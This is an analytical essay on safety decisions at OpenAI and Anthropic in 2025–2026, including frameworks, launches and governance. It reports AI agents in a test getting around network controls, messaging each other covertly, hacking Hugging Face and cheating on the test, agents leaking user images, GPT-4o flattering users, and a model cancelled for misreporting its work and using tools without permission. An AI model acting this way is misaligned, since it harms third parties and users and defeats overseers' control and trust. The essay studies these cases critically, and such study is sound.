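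By Sunday, April 27, GPT‑4o's sycophancy was obvious. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI can fairly say that real use exposed the fault within days and that it could restore the model quickly. But it had released the update to a small group first, and the results were misleading because those users liked being flattered. A bigger trial would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. Paid testers did notice something odd, and listening to them would have meant delaying one of several routine updates, a very small sacrifice for a safety decision.

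OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good.

### Teenagers and sexual content

The sycophancy episode also made OpenAI notice how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Some of them were children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

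OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. It also announced a system that would estimate users' ages and default to the under-18 version when it was unsure. This has a drawback for OpenAI, because it puts some paying adults in a more restricted product. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, dates the announcement of ChatGPT for Teens to August 18, 2026, and OpenAI published further protections for teenagers on October 30. These measures followed a lawsuit and a lot of bad publicity, so it is hard to say how many OpenAI would have adopted otherwise.

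OpenAI planned to loosen its restrictions for adults. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT from December, citing the principle of treating "adult users like adults". The company missed that date, saying it first wanted to get better at estimating ages, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI gave up a feature that some users would have paid for, but it also avoided a fight over children's access while it was already in court, so it had reasons of both caution and self-interest to shelve the plan.

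### The clause about competitors

OpenAI's rules for severe risks are in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023 and revised on April 15, 2025, ten days before the flattering update. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

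The new version also included a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so it would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
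- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which made tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. The case for the clause is a version of the argument for taking part. If a careless company has already released a dangerous model, OpenAI's restraint may protect nobody and send customers to that company.

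But other developers can reason in the same way. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective. It could also argue that this added little to the overall risk, since anyone refused by ChatGPT could go to the competitor. Every developer with a similar clause could likewise lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result. The duty to announce any adjustment is the most useful of the four conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it, whereas OpenAI judges the other three itself.

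On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement did not mention the competitor clause. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

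### The break-in at Hugging Face

The rewrite was partly a response to an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could hack. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they got around those controls, communicated with each other through unauthorized channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

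OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI saw early signs in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff fixed what they had found and restarted the hacking tests. The leaders handling the incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. On July 20 OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

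OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that it restarted the tests to meet a launch date. In its account, information failed to reach the right people. But it restarted the tests before it understood what had happened, with the safeguards still reduced.

The case for gradual release does not apply here, because the harm came from a model that no customer had used. The framework had a similar gap, since it required safeguards against severe harm during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating.

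OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but some people outside the company criticized how it handled the news. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman dodged questions about the incident at a press event two days after the disclosure. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the disclosure "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Announcing that its AI was powerful enough to hack another company does have some advertising value for OpenAI. But its full technical report, published on August 26, included the missed warnings in May, which a company interested only in publicity would have left out. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

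California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. What staff saw in May, and whom they told, bears on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and may therefore cost the company money.

### Astra and the cancelled launch

On August 7, 2026, less than three weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. By September 1, it was sure that Astra had this ability and, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

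OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already slowed down, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28. Much of the remaining research on Astra had to wait for more secure systems. OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of what models do and how they reason, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That percentage happens to match the 2023 pledge, but the pledge was a share of a broader total and was for research on future models rather than supervision of current ones.

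These were real sacrifices, but they were partly unavoidable. OpenAI had to repair its systems after its own agents took them over, and its framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the first alarm. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out OpenAI's reasons for thinking the release was safe. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modeled on the July incident, giving the models a chance to attack surrounding systems when they were stuck on a task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. At launch, only a small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

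OpenAI delayed the release, added guardrails and restricted the most dangerous part of the product, which is roughly what a safety framework is for. It still sold the model to the general public within weeks of rating it Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI also kept some of the business it might have lost by limiting the model's hacking abilities, since it launched a separate product, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5.

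Demand for Astra makes a pause in training less of a sacrifice for OpenAI, since it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers. By September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At a staff meeting around the same time, Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause coordinated with competitors.

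Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models on its own. It had disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorization. In another case, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and leaked users' images to public chatbot services. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it gave no figure to verify this.

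On September 28, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

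OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence in its favor. Seventeen months earlier, the company had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it did so in this case. It gave up a more capable model in a month when it had already launched three others, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

There are still reasons to discount it somewhat. Those three launches gave OpenAI plenty of new products to sell. A model that lies about its work and uses tools without permission is also a bad product, especially for businesses. The announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), when looking responsible was useful. The gap was also short, since Epoch AI published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven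 weeks later, on November 17.

The decision also differed from the one in April 2025 in that the researchers who objected could cite GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results on OpenAI's own alignment tests. In 2025 the testers had only a feeling, which the numbers contradicted. OpenAI promised to listen in that situation too, but the cancellation doesn't show whether it would.

### Resignations and a call for shared limits

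The cancellation did not satisfy everyone on the safety team. David Robinson, who led the team's work on transparency, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

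Robinson's objection challenges the basic reasoning behind gradual release. Trial and error works when the errors are small and reversible, like the flattering update, which OpenAI reversed in about a day. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about safety frameworks. Aviation and nuclear power improved by learning from accidents, but an AI-enabled biological weapon could do so much harm that the lesson would come too late. The July break-in fell between these extremes, and OpenAI learned from it only after another company had been harmed.

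On October 29 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment for situations that no instruction covers. This may well improve behavior, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model has violated a general value than a specific rule. OpenAI released the flattering update even though the earlier Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

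A month later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers could raise as they became more confident in their safety methods. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

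Altman and Brockman wanted common standards so that companies would not fall behind for being cautious. The 2025 competitor clause addressed the same worry by letting OpenAI lower its own requirements, whereas the new proposal would raise everyone else's. But they did not explain who would enforce the proposal. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs.

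## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a competitor

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first. Five years later, some of OpenAI's senior staff felt much the same way about OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, left too, along with several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3. In May 2021 they announced Anthropic, with $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who had long funded research on AI risk. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

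### What they disagreed about

OpenAI announced the departures on December 29, 2020, in a friendly statement. It described a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and Altman wished the group well. Companies rarely publicize disputes when they lose their head of research, so the statement is poor evidence of why the group left. It is better evidence of the plans they described to OpenAI, although they have since developed many products.

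Dario Amodei has explained why he left OpenAI several times, always years later. He told Fortune in 2023 that a group inside OpenAI believed models would keep improving as developers added computing power, and that scaling alone would not make them safe. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked selling AI. He had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself, but he objected to how OpenAI went about commercialization and had concluded that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that an AI company's leaders have to be trustworthy, because anyone working for insincere leaders is contributing to something bad.

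In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever led research alongside Amodei, so he had a stake in the dispute, and he was recalling it about five years later.

If these accounts are right, commercial direction mattered less than people often assume. Safety, trust and leadership are harder to separate as motives, because if the danger depends on how carefully a company trains and releases its models, it also depends on who runs the company. The founders sacrificed senior posts at a leading lab for a startup with no product, but they also got to run the company themselves.

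Anthropic's founders needed an argument beyond a disagreement over safety to justify building a competing frontier lab. People who thought OpenAI was reckless could have gone to a university or campaigned for regulation instead.

### The argument for taking part

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he once found it a "haunting question" whether to work in AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it. A careful company could therefore make AI safer overall than it would be if the company didn't exist. That conclusion rests on four premises:

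1. Other people will build powerful AI anyway.
2. Research on making it safe needs frontier models.
3. Frontier models need revenue.
4. A leading company can set norms for the industry and inform the law.

By 2026 it was clear that others would build powerful AI. If Anthropic had closed, OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese labs would have kept working. But the argument holds only if AI would also arrive about as soon without Anthropic. Showing that would take evidence that competitors' schedules didn't depend on what Anthropic was doing, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of Anthropic's chatbot when they released ChatGPT, which suggests that Anthropic did affect their schedule. In 2020, when fewer labs were trying to build powerful AI, it was also less certain that others would succeed without Anthropic's founders. Several of those founders had written the papers on scaling and GPT-3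 that persuaded others to try.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's 2023 statement, argues that safety research needs frontier models because some safety methods work only on large models and some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Safety findings from small models that fail on large ones would support this, and there is no reason to doubt that such cases exist. But they would show only that researchers need access to a frontier model, not that they need to own one. Amodei now wants labs to take in "embedded evaluators", outside experts with the same access as employees. If they can do useful work at Anthropic, safety researchers could have done useful work at OpenAI with the same access. A defender of Anthropic would answer that OpenAI's leaders might have refused to grant it.

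The need for revenue is the best supported of the four. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, which suggests that customers have been paying for most of what it spends. It is less clear whether a cautious lab has to be in the lead, since following is much cheaper. Amodei concedes in a footnote that his strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

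The claim about norms and law would need evidence that other companies adopted Anthropic's practices, that they would not have done so otherwise, and that the practices changed what those companies released. Anthropic has published its own assessment of some of these points.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei calls the way a leader sets norms a "race to the top". He thinks a company known for a responsible practice attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, companies drop precautions to keep up with each other. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Amodei is the only source for this, but it is plausible because AI companies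 compete so hard for researchers.

Anthropic's main attempt to start such a race was its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results in an assessment published with the policy's third version. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies added filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks by law. Anthropic also found that the policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards.

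Anthropic also hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also out before such studies finish.

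Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and Anthropic concluded that a company acting alone might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. Partly for that reason, it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause.

Competitors mostly copied Anthropic in ways that took little effort and required little restraint. Even these changes may have had another cause, because the British government was asking labs to publish safety policies before its November 2023 AI summit.

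On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Within hours, Altman announced that "we will do the same" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Two days later, President Trump dismissed the idea behind Amodei's call as a "sick conspiracy". Amodei writes that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

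The race to the top has not happened in every area. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business. One was making its biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them. Amodei offered this as proof of sacrifice, and it is decent proof. But he added that competitors sometimes use the strictness to sell against Anthropic, when a race to the top should lead them to match it.

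### Objections and replies

Critics most often say that a safety-minded lab still adds a competitor to the race. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* charged that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Its signers probably shared little beyond their distrust of Anthropic, since they ranged from Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that has long warned of extinction, to Guillaume Verdon, an advocate of faster AI development. Karpf (2026) is more sympathetic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granting that Amodei's worry may be genuine. But he points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while winning it, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

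Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this. But he argues that a leading company has more power to raise standards at other companies, that Anthropic has repeatedly given up part of its lead, and that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if democracies stopped. He now proposes legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself, which would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

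The reply about other countries is a reason for someone to stay at the frontier, but not obviously for another American company to join it. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic will take in evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the industry does. That is consistent with wanting a law, but it also means that Anthropic adds to the pressure it complains about until there is one.

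Another worry is that earning money changes people. Each of the seven founders who control Anthropic owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of that, which is a serious answer to the charge of greed, although it would leave each with about $4 billion.

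It is a weaker answer to a subtler version of the worry. Someone who believes the mission requires staying in front has an unselfish reason to want every sale, and may stop noticing when sales and safety conflict. Anthropic's record suggests it still notices sometimes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost and a relatively strong safety culture, but thinks that culture is still inadequate.

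The argument for taking part can justify almost anything, which is the objection I find hardest to answer. If the alternative is always a less careful company in the lead, it is right to raise more money, build a bigger model or loosen a promise that slows the company down. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. By 2026 it was a market leader that accepted speeding up the field as a drawback of its strategy.

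Amodei's best reply is that the argument does rule things out. He can cite his nine decisions, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A company can guard against this drift by deciding in advance what would make it stop, or by giving someone else the power to stop it.

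### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic tried to do the second through its legal structure. Its status as a public benefit corporation does little to make directors put safety first, so it matters who chooses them. Anthropic gave the power to choose most of them to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single special share that lets it appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

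Founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust isn't public, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Four of the five seats have occupants:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organization
- Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS
- Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve
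- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety, so they will probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

The founders had no extra votes until 2026. The Information reported that August, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that the company was preparing to give them some, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, set out five classes of stock:

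| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
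| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing control because Class F is a single share with no financial value. Their control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group, although Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

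This arrangement protects Anthropic's purpose very well from investors, but less clearly from the founders. The trust can replace a majority of the board, and the board can replace a chief executive. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees might well do so, since most of OpenAI's employees backed Altman when its board fired him in 2023. Sutskever and Brockman had objected in 2017 to giving Musk sole control of OpenAI. Anthropic spreads control among seven people, which is better, but they left together because they trusted each other, so they may be less likely to check one another.

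It is also unclear who could stop a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave that decision to the board (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). OpenAI has agreed with California's attorney general that its nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

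Outside shareholders get very little say. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares, roughly 6% of the company, for about $93.5 billion. According to the prospectus, buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes would matter if most of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote, because the founders' share of the vote would then be split the same way as the Class A votes. Nasdaq also exempts Anthropic from the rule that the committee nominating directors must be independent, because the trust controls the board. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

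Investors who can't outvote the founders can still put pressure on them by selling their shares, because a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive to raise money for chips. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's stock can also sue over its public purpose.

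## Anthropic's pause promise and its decisions about releasing Claude

In the spring of 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, and decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It withdrew that promise in 2026, though it has since restricted one model and delayed another. Anthropic gave something up in most of these decisions, so they are better evidence of its priorities than its founders' accounts of why they left OpenAI.

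### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023 that it had used Claude for safety research because it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It began offering the model to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had shrunk. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected holding Claude back was right but that it wasn't clear-cut.

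In hindsight, Anthropic seems to have given up a lot by delaying Claude's release. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and some of them might have used Claude instead. But Anthropic could not have known this in mid-2022, as ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic also had no consumer product and had raised $580 million that April, so it was under little immediate pressure to sell.

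Anthropic's actions fit its stated motive. It held Claude back while a release would have shown the world something new, and sold it once ChatGPT had made secrecy pointless. The delay didn't prevent a race, which began as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT. By March 2024, Anthropic was advertising Claude 3 Opus as better than GPT-4 on common tests, so it was no longer trying to stay behind the public frontier.

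### How the pause promise worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter protections before going further. Anthropic grouped the rules into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no real catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic later explained that it had left the higher levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what protections such models would need.

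The promise to pause followed from these rules, since Anthropic would have to stop if a model was about to reach a level and the protections weren't ready. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards.

A pause promise works only if the company notices a danger threshold before crossing it. The first version of Anthropic's promise required tests every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. Anthropic was also supposed to design the tests so that a model that passed would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. If the model then grew fourfold before the next test, it would still need one and a half times as much.

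A year later Anthropic admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and, in one area, not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. In version 2.0, in October 2024, it dropped the fixed margin because it couldn't measure one with confidence, and it extended the three-month interval to six months.

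The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the early versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

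### The third level in practice

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it hadn't established that it did. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%.

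The main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous material while Claude is still writing it. In a test Anthropic published in early 2025, an early version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but running the model took 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic also planned slower checks, in which a model that needs little computing power scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model. To protect Claude's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it, the company planned to require more than one person to approve access and to plant fake weights as bait.

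This is the clearest case of the policy changing a product. Anthropic had a model ready to sell and was unsure whether the threshold applied, but it chose the more burdensome option of acting as if it did. It later described the burden on its operations as reasonable, so the case doesn't show what it would have done if the protections had been ruinous or unfinished.

Anthropic also made the rules easier to meet shortly before the launch. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. On May 14, eight days before the launch, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users finding a jailbreak. That argument is plausible, but people may reasonably wonder whether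 Anthropic dropped the requirement because it would soon have had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought every developer ought to do. Williams and Freund list what it removed or weakened:

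- Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it can't keep risks acceptable.
- It no longer sets out required safety levels beyond the next threshold.
- It no longer promises security strong enough to keep governments from stealing its models. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calls this Security Level 4, and Anthropic now only recommends it to the industry.
- It dropped the threshold for a model that could do an entry-level AI researcher's job, along with the duty to argue in writing that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.
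- It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and no longer mentions hacking, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold.

Existing protections stayed in place. For future models, the policy names four abilities:

| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
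| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, with roughly Level 4 security |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its own successors | Publish what it knows about the model's abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors the model | Make a strong case that AI won't carry out such sabotage |
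| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research better security, log and analyze its AI development, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong case that neither states nor insiders, including the chief executive, could misuse the model |

Anthropic's plans get vaguer as the AI abilities they cover get more dangerous. In the first row it promises a particular level of protection, but in the last row it mostly promises projects and says it can't guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

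It added two kinds of document. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of its target date. The second, a Risk Report published every three to six months, covers Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

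Under version 3.0, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

### The promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the pause promise. It refers to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the research threshold in the last row of the table.

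If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay if necessary to do so. If only one competitor adopts a better protection, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to do so but won't necessarily delay development or release.

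Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Clear evidence of a safe lead will therefore be hard to find.

OpenAI's clause about competitors lets it lower its protections if others are careless. Anthropic had a similar exception before 2026. Anthropic now starts with lower protections for future models and promises to strengthen them if its competitors do the same or if it is far enough ahead. The two approaches could lead to the same protections, but only the first requires a company to announce that it is lowering its standards.

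Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February:

- In version 3.1, on April 2, it clarified the research threshold and wrote that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.
- In version 3.2, on April 29, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
- In version 3.3, on May 26, it redefined the threshold for new biological weapons. A model now has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, which is a higher bar than helping a team significantly, but the weapon only has to be about as deadly as COVID-19.
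- In version 3.4, on July 8, it revised the research threshold again and limited the complete Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Other cleared staff get a lightly redacted version.

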